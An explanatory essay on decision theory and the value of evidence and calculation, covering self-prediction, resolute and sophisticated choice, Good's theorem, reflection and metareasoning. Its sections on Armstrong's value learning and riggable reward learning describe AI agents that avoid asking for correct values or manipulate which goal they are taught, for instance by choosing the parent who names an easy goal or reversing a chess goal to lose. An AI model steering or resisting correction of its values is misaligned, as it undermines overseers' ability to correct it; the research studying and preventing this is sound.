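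For the smoker, let u be 10 for stopping and 4 for continuing, and let v be 0 for stopping and t for continuing. If t is 3, he would stop, since 10 is more than 4 + 3. Resisting temptation lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7, but this is still more than the 6 for abstaining, so he starts. If t is 8, he would continue, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, as it was for Hammond's sophisticated teenager. If t is 5, he would stop, since 10 is more than 9, but the menu is worth only 5. He therefore abstains even though he correctly predicts that he would stop, whereas in Strotz's account an agent avoids a temptation only if it expects to give in.

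Gul and Pesendorfer later extended the model to an infinite horizon to fit the experiments on earlier and later rewards while keeping preferences consistent over time. Preferences stay consistent because an item's worth can depend on what the agent turned down. For the smoker, stopping is worth 10 if continuing was impossible and 7 if stopping meant resisting a temptation of 3. A ranking of outcomes could include the effect of temptation by listing "stopping after a struggle" separately, much as it could list "nothing, after refusing a sure 2,400 dollars".

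Set betweenness excludes agents that want to keep their options open, such as the diner who valued a menu of salad and steak above either dish alone.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers debate a similar case, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will do an adequate job.

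According to *actualism*, he ought to decline, because what matters is what he would actually do after accepting. According to *possibilism*, he ought to accept, because the best course of action open to him is to accept and then write the review. Nobody will prevent him from writing it, and he could do so if he chose.

The objection to possibilism is that a professor who follows its advice today will leave the editor with no review. Critics of actualism object that it excuses him because of his own vice, so the less reliable he is, the fewer invitations he is obliged to accept. Jackson and Pargetter, who defended actualism, replied that he still ought to accept *and* write. They denied only that he ought to accept, which means giving up the natural principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each.

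The actualist's advice matches sophisticated choice. The possibilist recommends the first step of the resolute agent's plan but does nothing to ensure the second, so a professor who agrees to write a review on possibilist grounds and then delays ends up where the naive smoker does. This can happen without any change in his ranking, since he may always want the review written and still not write it. The actualist and the possibilist disagree about whether he may treat his own future free choices as fixed facts, as he would treat tomorrow's weather. He has to do so to predict what will happen if he agrees. It doesn't follow that he can cite those choices as an excuse, and much of possibilism's appeal comes from the question of whether they excuse him.

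### Two stories with the same tree

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn (2009) argues that sophisticated choice and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases. He also argues that a decision tree can't show which case the agent is in, even if it records the agent's probabilities and utilities at every choice point. He supports this claim with pairs of stories that share a tree but seem to call for different choices.

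In one example, an agent now values X at 1 and Y at 0. She can protect this preference and later choose X, or she can leave it exposed. If she leaves it exposed, it is equally likely to survive or to reverse, which would make Y worth 1 and X worth 0 to her.

In the first story, a travel brochure she is reading late in the evening has made her want a trip that costs 3,000 euros. X is booking it. She can resolve to go to the agency first thing in the morning, or sleep on it. Spohn thinks that many people would distrust the brochure's appeal and sleep on it. In the second story, she is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods she considers overpriced even at 5 euros. X is buying nothing. She can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk letting them talk her into a purchase. Here ignoring them seems sensible.

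By her present utilities, protecting the preference is worth 1 and exposing it is worth 1/2, because there is an even chance that she will choose Y. A sophisticated agent who calculates this way both books the trip and ignores the hawkers. If she instead values each later choice by the ranking she will have when she makes it, exposing the preference is also worth 1, since she will get what she then wants, and the two options tie in both stories. Because the numbers are the same in both stories, any rule that uses only the numbers must give the same advice in both. The stories differ because she thinks a night's sleep improves her judgement and a hawker's patter doesn't.

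One could try to include this difference in the outcomes, for instance by listing "a trip booked in a rush of excitement" as one of them. Spohn concedes that this might work for his examples, but expects that someone could construct new pairs to defeat each refinement. He doubts that either side could win such a contest.

His other pair concerns beliefs, and it is less convincing. A patient can take a test that has an even chance of showing whether he has a disease. A traveller who knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11 may forget one of the times overnight and become sure of the other. In both cases, Spohn assigns a probability of 1/4 to becoming sure of each possibility and 1/2 to remaining unsure. But the test makes the patient sure of the truth, while the traveller is as likely to become sure of the wrong time as the right one, and he can take this into account in his present probabilities.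 With Spohn's utilities, the test raises the patient's expected utility from 0 to 1, and the risk of forgetting lowers the traveller's from 0 to −1. By ordinary expected utility, therefore, the patient should take the test and the traveller should write the times down. A new taste can't be right or wrong in this way, so this reply doesn't help with the trip and the hawkers.

### Ranking one's own future points of view

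*Reflective choice* (Spohn, 2025) supplies the missing information by adding the agent's own subjective assessment of which changes in its decision situation would be favourable. A decision situation here is the set of beliefs and desires with which the agent faces a choice. The rule of reflective choice determines how the assessment affects the decision.

Spohn (1999) had already worked out a detailed rule of this kind in *Strategic Rationality*. The agent first predicts what it will choose in each later situation, given the beliefs and desires it will have then. It then values that choice from the best point of view it could reach, the one it would have if it underwent the favourable changes and escaped the unfavourable ones. Finally, it picks the option with the highest value.

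Spohn's example is a dinner party at which he expects to get drunk. Taking a cab both ways is worth −40. If he drives there, he values the whole evening, while sober, at −50 if he also drives home and −30 if he takes a cab back. When drunk, he will value driving home at −5 because he will dismiss the risk of an accident. He predicts that he would drive home, so he values driving there at −50 and orders a cab for both journeys. The plan worth −30, driving there and taking a cab back, corresponds to trying smoking once. For a purely unfavourable change like this one, the rule agrees with Strotz's consistent planning.

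If the holidaymaker regards the change from a night's sleep as an improvement, she judges both options from her later, rested point of view. Resolving to book is worth 1/2, because her rested self is equally likely to value the trip at 1 or at 0. Sleeping on it is worth 1, because she will then choose whatever she prefers. If she regards exposure to the hawkers as a change for the worse, she keeps her present point of view, from which closing her mind is worth 1 and listening is worth 1/2. The rule gives the intuitive answer in both stories. If a change is neither better nor worse, which is how Spohn suggests one might see ageing, each self's choices are judged by that self's own standards.

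The rule is demanding. It assumes that the agent can compare its possible selves' utilities on a single scale. It also allows no trade-offs between superior and inferior points of view, so the pleasure of being a contented idiot can't justify becoming one. With four successive choices and two possible later situations at each step, the full calculation already involves 56 decision situations, and Spohn doubts that anyone has ever thought through their position so completely.

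This second ranking doesn't remove the original self-reference, because the agent still has to predict its later choices from its later desires. The ranking only determines whose evaluation of those choices counts, and the agent makes it from its present point of view. A person might now regard joining a sect as a loss of judgement, but after joining regard it as the wisest thing she ever did. The rule uses her assessment at the time she decides, so under it she should stay out today, but might be right to stay in once she had joined. A third ranking, of ways to assess changes, would have the same problem.

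The self-reference is now one level up, but it need not be circular at that level. In the 1999 version, each later situation has its own ranking of the situations that could follow it, and the sequence ends at the last choice, so the agent can work backwards from there as usual. A circle like the Truth Teller's would arise only if the agent counted a change as favourable because it was going to choose that change.

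Spohn, in *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, gives a further reason for the ascent. He objects that the rival rules split a person into stages that each pursue their own interest, whereas people try to integrate the points of view they might come to have. The second ranking allows for that effort, on the assumption that the person's present idea of a better point of view is the one to trust.

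### Reasons to keep to a plan

Edward McClennen made the main case for resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Spohn finds resolute choice most plausible where sophisticated choice leads to an outcome worse than another available one by every ranking involved. Suppose a clinic can make the smoker stop after one try, for a fee that lowers the worth of trying once from 10 to 8. The sophisticated smoker pays, because abstaining is worth only 6. The resolute smoker stops unaided and gets 10. Even after starting, when the smoker would most like to continue, he prefers stopping without having paid to stopping after paying. The resolute smoker's outcome is therefore better than the sophisticated smoker's by both the earlier and the later ranking.

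The main reply is that the later self has no reason to comply. By the second choice, the smoker has already made his decision about the clinic. He can stop or continue, and he now ranks continuing first. Strotz had already written that it isn't rational to follow a plan merely because it was optimal at an earlier date. The saved fee is a reason for the smoker to be glad if he is someone who keeps to his plans, but it doesn't make stopping any better for him now.

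Defenders of resolute choice can answer that the smoker is still the person who made the plan. Spohn observes that the rule makes sense only if this is so, because in a game between separate players, one player can't decide for another. But this doesn't settle the matter, because a person can change his mind, and the smoker's new ranking is as much his own as the old one was.

At the first choice, the two rules disagree less than they seem to. If the smoker knows that he will keep to his plan, then "he will stop" is the correct forecast, and he should start under sophisticated choice too. If he is unsure whether his resolve will hold, he can weigh the chances as in "take 6 or wait". Starting unaided beats abstaining if the probability that it will hold is above 1/3, and beats using the clinic if that probability is above 2/3. The real disagreement is about whether it is rational, at the second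 choice, to act against one's current ranking.

Keeping to a plan is easier to defend if the later self has no contrary preference. Hammond gives an example in which a couple prefers one option to another only when both partners do. Suppose they are choosing among four houses. One partner ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3 from best to worst and the other 1, 3, 2, 4, so they agree only that house 1 is better than house 3 and house 2 is better than house 4. Houses 1 and 4 are in the north, and houses 2 and 3 are in the south. If they move north intending to take house 1, they will have no shared preference between it and house 4, so they could end up with house 4. Both of them like that house less than house 2, which they gave up by moving north. They can avoid this by remembering their plan and taking house 1, which doesn't go against any preference they share. Hammond worries that once forgone options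 matter, the couple may also have to consider houses they passed over before the decision tree began, so the tree no longer describes their whole problem.

Spohn tentatively suggests that the smoker, who does have a contrary preference, should value continuing less once he realises that his desires are leading to an outcome he judges inferior. Stopping may then be best by his current ranking. Spohn expects critics to find this change as miraculous as resolute choice. He answers by distinguishing how a person evaluates something from how strongly it motivates him. The smoker can revise his evaluation simply by judging that it ought to be different, but Spohn admits that in addiction this judgement may have little effect on what he does.

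## Gathering evidence before choosing

The smoker had reason to worry about his later choices because smoking would change what he wanted. An agent that expects only to learn something usually has less reason to worry, but this depends on how it will respond to what it learns. It therefore has to predict its response before it can value the evidence.

Suppose an agent can accept a gamble that pays +10 or −10 with equal probability, or decline it and get 0. Without more information, both options are worth 0 to her. A free test would show her in advance how the gamble will turn out. If she expects to gamble after a good result and decline after a bad one, she gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the test is worth 5. If she expects to decline after a good result and gamble after a bad one, she gets 0 half the time and −10 the other half, so the test is worth −5 and she should pay up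 to 5 to avoid it. If she gives probability q to the first pattern and 1 − q to the second, the test is worth 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5, so she gains from it only if q is above 1/2.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision for an agent that will use it well. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the proof as a change in the order of two operations.

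For each option a and each possible result e, let g(a, e) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a given e. Adding up g(a, e) over all the results gives the present expected utility of a. An agent that chooses now can therefore get

maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

while an agent that sees the result and then takes the best option can expect

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e)

Choosing after seeing the result never gives a lower figure than choosing now, because picking the best option for each result does at least as well as using one option for all of them. It gives a higher figure unless a single option is best whatever the result. In the example, g is 5 for gambling with a good result, −5 for gambling with a bad one, and 0 for declining. Choosing now yields 0, the larger of 5 − 5 for gambling and 0 for declining. Choosing after the test yields 5 + 0 = 5, because the agent gambles only if the result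 is good.

The theorem also covers imperfect tests. If the probability of winning is p, gambling is worth 20p − 10, so having the choice is worth 20p − 10 or 0, whichever is greater. A graph of this value against p is flat up to 1/2 and then rises. Because the graph bends only upwards, the average of its heights at two points is never below its height midway between them. A test that moves p from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, therefore raises the expected value from 0 to (6 + 0)/2 = 3. A test that moves p from 0.8 to either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability, adds nothing, because the agent will gamble whatever the result, and the average of 8 and 4 is the 6 it already expects.

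Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem, with a drawing of such a curve, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

### What the proof assumes about the later self

The proof assumes that running the test doesn't change the rest of the problem. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott and lights it to check that it's dry, so it's already used up when they need it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines what the proof assumes.

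The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise on the result and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Skyrms illustrates each part with a person who doesn't meet it. A prisoner of the villain Khan expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the test shows. A compulsive loser believes the result but picks the worst option. With the gamble above, each of them would expect to be 5 worse off for taking the test.

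Forgetting does less harm than misremembering. Suppose someone sees the test result on Monday and has to decide on Friday. If she remembers it with probability q and otherwise goes back to even odds, the test is worth 5q, which is never negative. If she instead becomes sure of the opposite whenever she fails to remember, the test is worth 10q − 5, as before, which is negative when q is below 1/2.

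Even an agent that meets all these conditions can't apply the theorem over and over. The theorem compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can put off its decision for any finite time. If it always accepts the information, it never acts. The agent with the button had the same problem, because no single day's wait left it worse off. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that the strategy never leads to a decision.

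### Reflection

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *reflection*. It says that if an agent supposes that its probability of rain on Sunday will be 0.7 by tomorrow evening, then on that supposition its probability should be 0.7 now. It follows that an agent's present probability should equal the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. For example, an agent that is equally likely to assign rain a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 tomorrow should assign it 0.7 today.

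An agent that is sure it will conditionalise satisfies reflection. Skyrms shows that reflection is enough for Good's theorem even if the agent can't state what it will have learned, as when it glimpses something in poor light or thinks a subject over. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had already extended the theorem to uncertain evidence like the glimpse, using Richard Jeffrey's rule for changing probabilities when nothing becomes certain.

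It isn't enough for an agent's present probability to equal the average of his possible later ones. Khan's prisoner will be sure of winning half the time and sure of losing the other half, so his average later probability of winning is 1/2, the same as his present one. But if he now supposes that he will later be sure of winning, he should be sure that he will lose. He violates reflection, and he is right to refuse the test.

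Simon Huttegger argued in the opposite direction in *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014). He assumed that genuine learning doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions, and derived a form of the reflection requirement for cases with finitely many possibilities. So an expected-utility maximiser that will know its own later probabilities welcomes free evidence before every possible decision if and only if it trusts its later opinions.

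The case of Ulysses is the standard objection to reflection as a general rule. He believes that the Sirens' song will make him stop thinking the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will later think them safe, he now thinks them dangerous, which doesn't seem irrational. Van Fraassen (1995) answered critics who used such examples with a new argument for reflection. It covers vague opinions as well as precise probabilities, and it doesn't depend on showing that violators would accept bets that lose them money. Skyrms instead treats reflection as a sign that the agent regards a coming change of belief as learning. Ulysses doesn't regard the song's effect as learning, so he blocks out the song or has himself tied up.

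Skyrms's reading fits Ulysses better, but it makes the extended theorem less informative. An agent must first decide, without the theorem's help, whether to trust what an experience will do to its beliefs. The theorem then gives the consequences for its choices. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise limits van Fraassen's principle to favourable changes of belief, and adds a backward-looking principle for unfavourable changes such as forgetting.

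### Trust without full reflection

Reflection is too strict for an agent that may later be unsure of its own opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from a more practical idea of trust, in which an agent trusts an adviser, who might be its later self, if it prefers to let the adviser's opinions settle any decision it faces.

One of their examples can be put in terms of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning. Its owner will later give it a 0.9 probability of winning if it is going to win, and 0.2 if it is going to lose. Reflection fails because, supposing that her later probability will be 0.9, she should now be certain that the ticket will win. The requirement about averages fails too, because her average later probability is 0.55, not her present 1/2. This can happen only if she will be unsure later what her own probability is, since otherwise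 she could infer the outcome from it. Yet her later probability will be closer to the truth than 1/2 in either case, so she should be happy to let it decide any bet on the ticket.

Now suppose she will give the ticket a probability of 0.2 if it is going to win and 0.8 if it is going to lose. Her average later probability is again 1/2, but she will bet on the ticket exactly when it is going to lose. A popular weaker version of reflection permits her to defer to these opinions. Under this version, she adopts the probabilities her later self would have *after* learning what its own probabilities were. Those informed probabilities are always correct in this example, but she will act on the uninformed ones.

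Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent prefers its later self's decisions in every possible decision problem if and only if it satisfies a condition they call *total trust*. This condition requires that, for any quantity, the agent's present estimate is at least t on the supposition that its later estimate is at least t. Applying this only to the probabilities of statements isn't enough. They give an example with three possibilities in which an agent passes that narrower test, even for conditional probabilities. The agent is certain to accept a bet later, because the bet will look good by any opinion it might come to have, but by its present probabilities it expects to lose 0.26 on the bet.

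An agent may trust its later self on some subjects but not others, just as we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old fruit. Ulysses could trust his later judgement of the Sirens' singing but not of the rocks. He would then want to hear the song before making any decision except how to steer. He roughly arranged this by having himself tied to the mast, where he could hear the song but not steer the ship.

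### Paying to avoid free evidence

An agent whose standards for choice differ from maximizing expected utility with precise probabilities can want to avoid free evidence, even if it expects to update correctly and choose sensibly by those standards.

One departure lets an agent have a range of probabilities where its evidence doesn't support a single figure. Suppose someone is about to bet on how a fair coin landed, and has no idea whether an obscure company made a profit last year. Her probability for the profit ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows both facts offers to tell her whether they match, meaning either heads and a profit or tails and no profit. If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if the company made a profit, so her probability of heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole range between 0.1 and 0.9. It spreads in the same way if they don't match, an effect statisticians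 call *dilation*.

Suppose the bet wins 10 units of utility on heads and loses 8 on tails, and she values each option by its lowest expected utility across her range of probabilities. The bet is worth 1 to her now. After either answer, its lowest expected utility is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.2, so she would decline it. She would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of utility to stop her friend from talking.

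Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such failures in 2008. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories. They describe the result as a conflict between the compelling views that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. A critic of imprecise beliefs can point out that the woman wants to accept the bet now even though she knows she will decline it later, whatever her friend says. Her defender can answer that she will then have unclear evidence about the coin that she lacks now, and that caution is a reasonable response to it.

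Another departure is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, which starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) = p. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that aren't certain.

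The gamble again pays +10 or −10, but the probability of winning is now 0.9. The cautious agent values gambling at −10 + 0.81 × 20 = 6.2. She can first take a free but imperfect test. The result is good with probability 0.75, in which case she is certain to win. Otherwise it is bad, and her chance of winning drops to 0.6. She would decline the gamble after a bad result because it would be worth −10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8. Taking the test therefore gives her a 0.75 chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625. This is 0.575 less than gambling without the test, so she would pay up to that amount to avoid seeing the result.

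An expected-utility maximiser would gamble even after a bad result, since the gamble would still be worth 2. The maximiser would have no use for the test, but wouldn't pay to avoid it.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that gathering more evidence isn't instrumentally rational if the gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. In the example, a bad result has a probability of 0.25, and 0.15 of that comes from cases in which the agent would have won, so a bad result is more likely than not to make her give up a win.

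Defenders of free evidence can blame her loss on her later choice rather than on the test. Before the test, the plan "look, then gamble whatever the result" is worth 6.2, the same as gambling now. She loses only because she won't gamble after a bad result. Her tastes and attitude to risk don't change, but risk-weighted utility violates independence, so the gamble's value after a bad result doesn't determine what it adds to the whole plan. If she resolutely followed whichever plan was best beforehand, free evidence could never harm her, because she could always plan to ignore the result.

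This restores the value of evidence, but it requires her to gamble at a point when gambling is worth −2.8 to her and declining is worth 0. People who thought the smoker had no reason to stop after one try will think that she has no reason to gamble. If she can't rely on herself to gamble, paying to avoid the test is sophisticated choice. It is hard to call the payment irrational without also objecting to her attitude to risk or to her later refusal to gamble. The theorem gives no independent argument against either, since its proof assumes expected utility.

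Good's theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, where an act's value depends partly on what the act would indicate about the world, but it holds under causal decision theories.

### Evidence about what is worth wanting

The agents discussed so far knew how they ranked outcomes and were unsure only of the facts. An agent may also be unsure which ranking is right and hope to find out. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values from people while acting on the values they already have.

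His example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because it values them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake at only 0.5. If it asks, it will do whatever it then believes is right.

Suppose the agent expects either answer with equal probability and judges its later act by its present, divided values. Asking leads to a cake half the time and three deaths the other half, which is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. This is less than the 1.5 it gets from causing three deaths without asking, so it refuses to ask, much as a person might avoid advice that would change her mind. If it instead judges each later act by the values it will have learned, asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it asks.

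Judging by the learned values creates a different problem if the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent stays evenly split until someone gives it the answer. It therefore prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, it would be eager to ask and would sacrifice something to get the answer.

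Armstrong models his remedy on the reflection principle. Whatever the agent does, its present probability that a given set of values is correct must equal the average probability it expects to have later. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking.

As with Khan's prisoner, a requirement about averages is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder, and will find out before acting whether cakes or deaths are easier. Without advice, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 1.5. Suppose it also knows that if it asks, it will be told that the harder thing is the right one. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder, so its average probability for each set of values remains 1/2, and the requirement holds.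 But after asking, it would make only one of the right thing, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement to hold conditional on every fact. For example, given that cakes are harder to make, the probability that cakes are right must be the same whether or not the agent asks.

He concedes that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. His alternative compensates the agent for each change of values. If the agent expects to achieve 8 by its old values and will achieve 3 by its new ones, the method adds a correction of 5 at the switch, so the agent has no reason to seek or resist the change. But the agent would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values, and it may have no motive to maintain its machinery for updating values.

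### Learning that the agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when an agent can steer what it learns. In the paper, a reward function assigns a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. As the agent learns, it assigns probabilities to several such functions, and its expected reward function is their average, weighted by those probabilities.

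A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn, and *riggable* if they can. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probability that each reward function is correct, so the agent learns about its reward only by finding out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

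Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A child who has learned to want to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for succeeding, while one who has learned to want to be a doctor gets 1, because succeeding as a banker is easier.

If the parents are certain to agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the process is uninfluenceable. By asking, the child learns something that was already settled, so Good's theorem applies. Without asking, the child would try banking, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Asking first has an expected value of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

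Suppose instead that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, not on the environment alone, so the process is influenceable.

If the child *knows* that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick the easier career by asking the mother, and will do so even if asking her costs 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either the banker's or the doctor's reward function, so the child gives up reward under both in order to choose which one it adopts. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable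 exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way.

The child ranks complete histories by the reward function that each history would teach it. This ranking is fixed, and the child can maximise it by ordinary backward induction, so its choices are consistent and not circular. "Ask the mother and become a banker", for example, has a definite place in the ranking. But the ranking favours histories in which the child is taught an easy goal, whereas the point of asking was to discover which goal was right.

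Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid with the parents on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still went to hear her say it before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, stayed evenly divided between the two careers and took the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, taking the money earned −0.1, while taking the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

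An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white (heads) or black (tails), and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. The probability that it will want white to win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 excludes this case because, given that the coin lands heads, the reversal changes the probability of wanting white to win from 1 to 0.

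A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to what *would have* happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its instructions refer instead to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a note. On the grid, Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct career as the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. The agent that knew she would say "banker" then went directly to the money, and the one that knew she would say "doctor" went directly to the stethoscope.

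This stops the agent from manipulating the lesson, but the mother may still be wrong. It also requires the designers to specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so letting people correct mistakes also gives the agent a way to manipulate the process. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends the idea of conserved expectations to agents that refine their values by reflecting on them.

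## Thinking longer before choosing

An agent can also learn without new evidence, by working out what follows from what it already knows. As with a test, it has to predict how it will use the result before it can decide whether the calculation is worth doing.

### What a calculation reveals

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Or she may be unsure because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she hasn't worked that out. In that case she can find the answer without observing anything.

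Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. Its laws require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is 7, then "the digit is 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2", because a mathematical truth follows from anything. An agent that obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Such an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so it would gain nothing from calculating.

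Conditionalisation doesn't help, because it is a rule for updating on something that was uncertain. An agent that obeys the laws of probability already gives the true digit a probability of 1, so conditionalising on it changes nothing. An agent that gives the true digit a lower probability has already broken the laws on which conditionalisation depends.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version in which one option pays 0.6 and the other pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The standard theory recommends the second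 option if the digit is 1 and the first if it is 0. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. The paper's own theory concerns agents that learn to make such choices over a long series of bets.

The philosophers Ian Hacking and Jaakko Hintikka suggested letting an agent treat some logically impossible states as possible. Someone who hasn't computed a decimal digit of π can then consider ten worlds, one for each value the digit could take. Nine of these are logically impossible, and the calculation eliminates them. If she has probabilities for the ten worlds, she can value the calculation as she would value a test. Good's theorem then applies to calculations that use no resources, under the same assumptions about what she will do with the result.

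### The value of a computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard account of when to stop thinking. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and then continues optimally, minus the computation's cost. If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models.

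Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The agent can work out which, but doing so reduces its payoff by 1. If it chooses without calculating, its expected payoff is 5 from either option. If it calculates first, it will take B when B is worth 10 and A otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5. The value of the computation is therefore 6.5 − 5 = 1.5.

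This assumes that the agent will act on the answer. If it does so with probability q and otherwise takes A, thinking first is worth 4 + 2.5q, which exceeds 5 only if q is above 0.4. Thinking must also have a reasonable chance of changing the agent's choice. If B were worth 10 with probability 0.9, the agent should take B at once for an expected 9, because thinking first would be worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 8.5.

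### Calculations that help only together

Because the definition assumes that the agent "continues optimally", the value of one calculation depends on which others will follow. Suppose B is worth 10 if two remote binary digits of π are the same and 0 if they differ. Computing each digit reduces the payoff by 1. Knowing only one digit still leaves an even chance that B is worth 10, so an agent that treats each calculation as its last values each at −1. It therefore computes neither digit and gets 5.

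But after computing the first digit, the agent would be in the earlier situation, where one more calculation settles the matter and thinking is worth 6.5. Starting is therefore worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, and the first calculation is worth 0.5. The agent gets this value only if it also computes the second digit. If it will do so with probability q, starting is worth 4 + 1.5q, so it should start only if q is above 2/3.

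Looking one step ahead can also lead an agent to the wrong calculation. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it tries anything. It has three tests:

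- It can check whether it is inside a building. If so, the gap is a staircase, but a staircase gives this result only half the time.
- It can drop something and listen. A sound rules out a canyon, and silence rules out a staircase.
- It can look for a way round. Finding one rules out a canyon.

Neither the second nor the third test can identify the gap on its own, but if the robot hears nothing and then finds a way round, the gap must be a hole. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check for a building, which gives it an expected utility of 1/3. If it has time for two, it should drop something first, then check for a building if it hears a sound and look for a way round if it doesn't. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12. Checking for a building first would still give only 1/3, even with a second test. Conitzer and Sandholm's model covers calculations as well as physical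 tests.

One-step estimates are nonetheless popular because they take little computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent using them may stop too early but never too late, because whenever continuing is better by the one-step estimate, the best policy also continues. They also prove that stopping is right if it is better by that estimate now and in every situation that further calculation could lead to. The two-digit example fails this test, since continuing is better by the estimate once the agent knows one digit. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the one-step method is optimal when each calculation improves the decision less than the one before. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that algorithms using one-step estimates did well in experiments even though they don't account for later opportunities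 to think.

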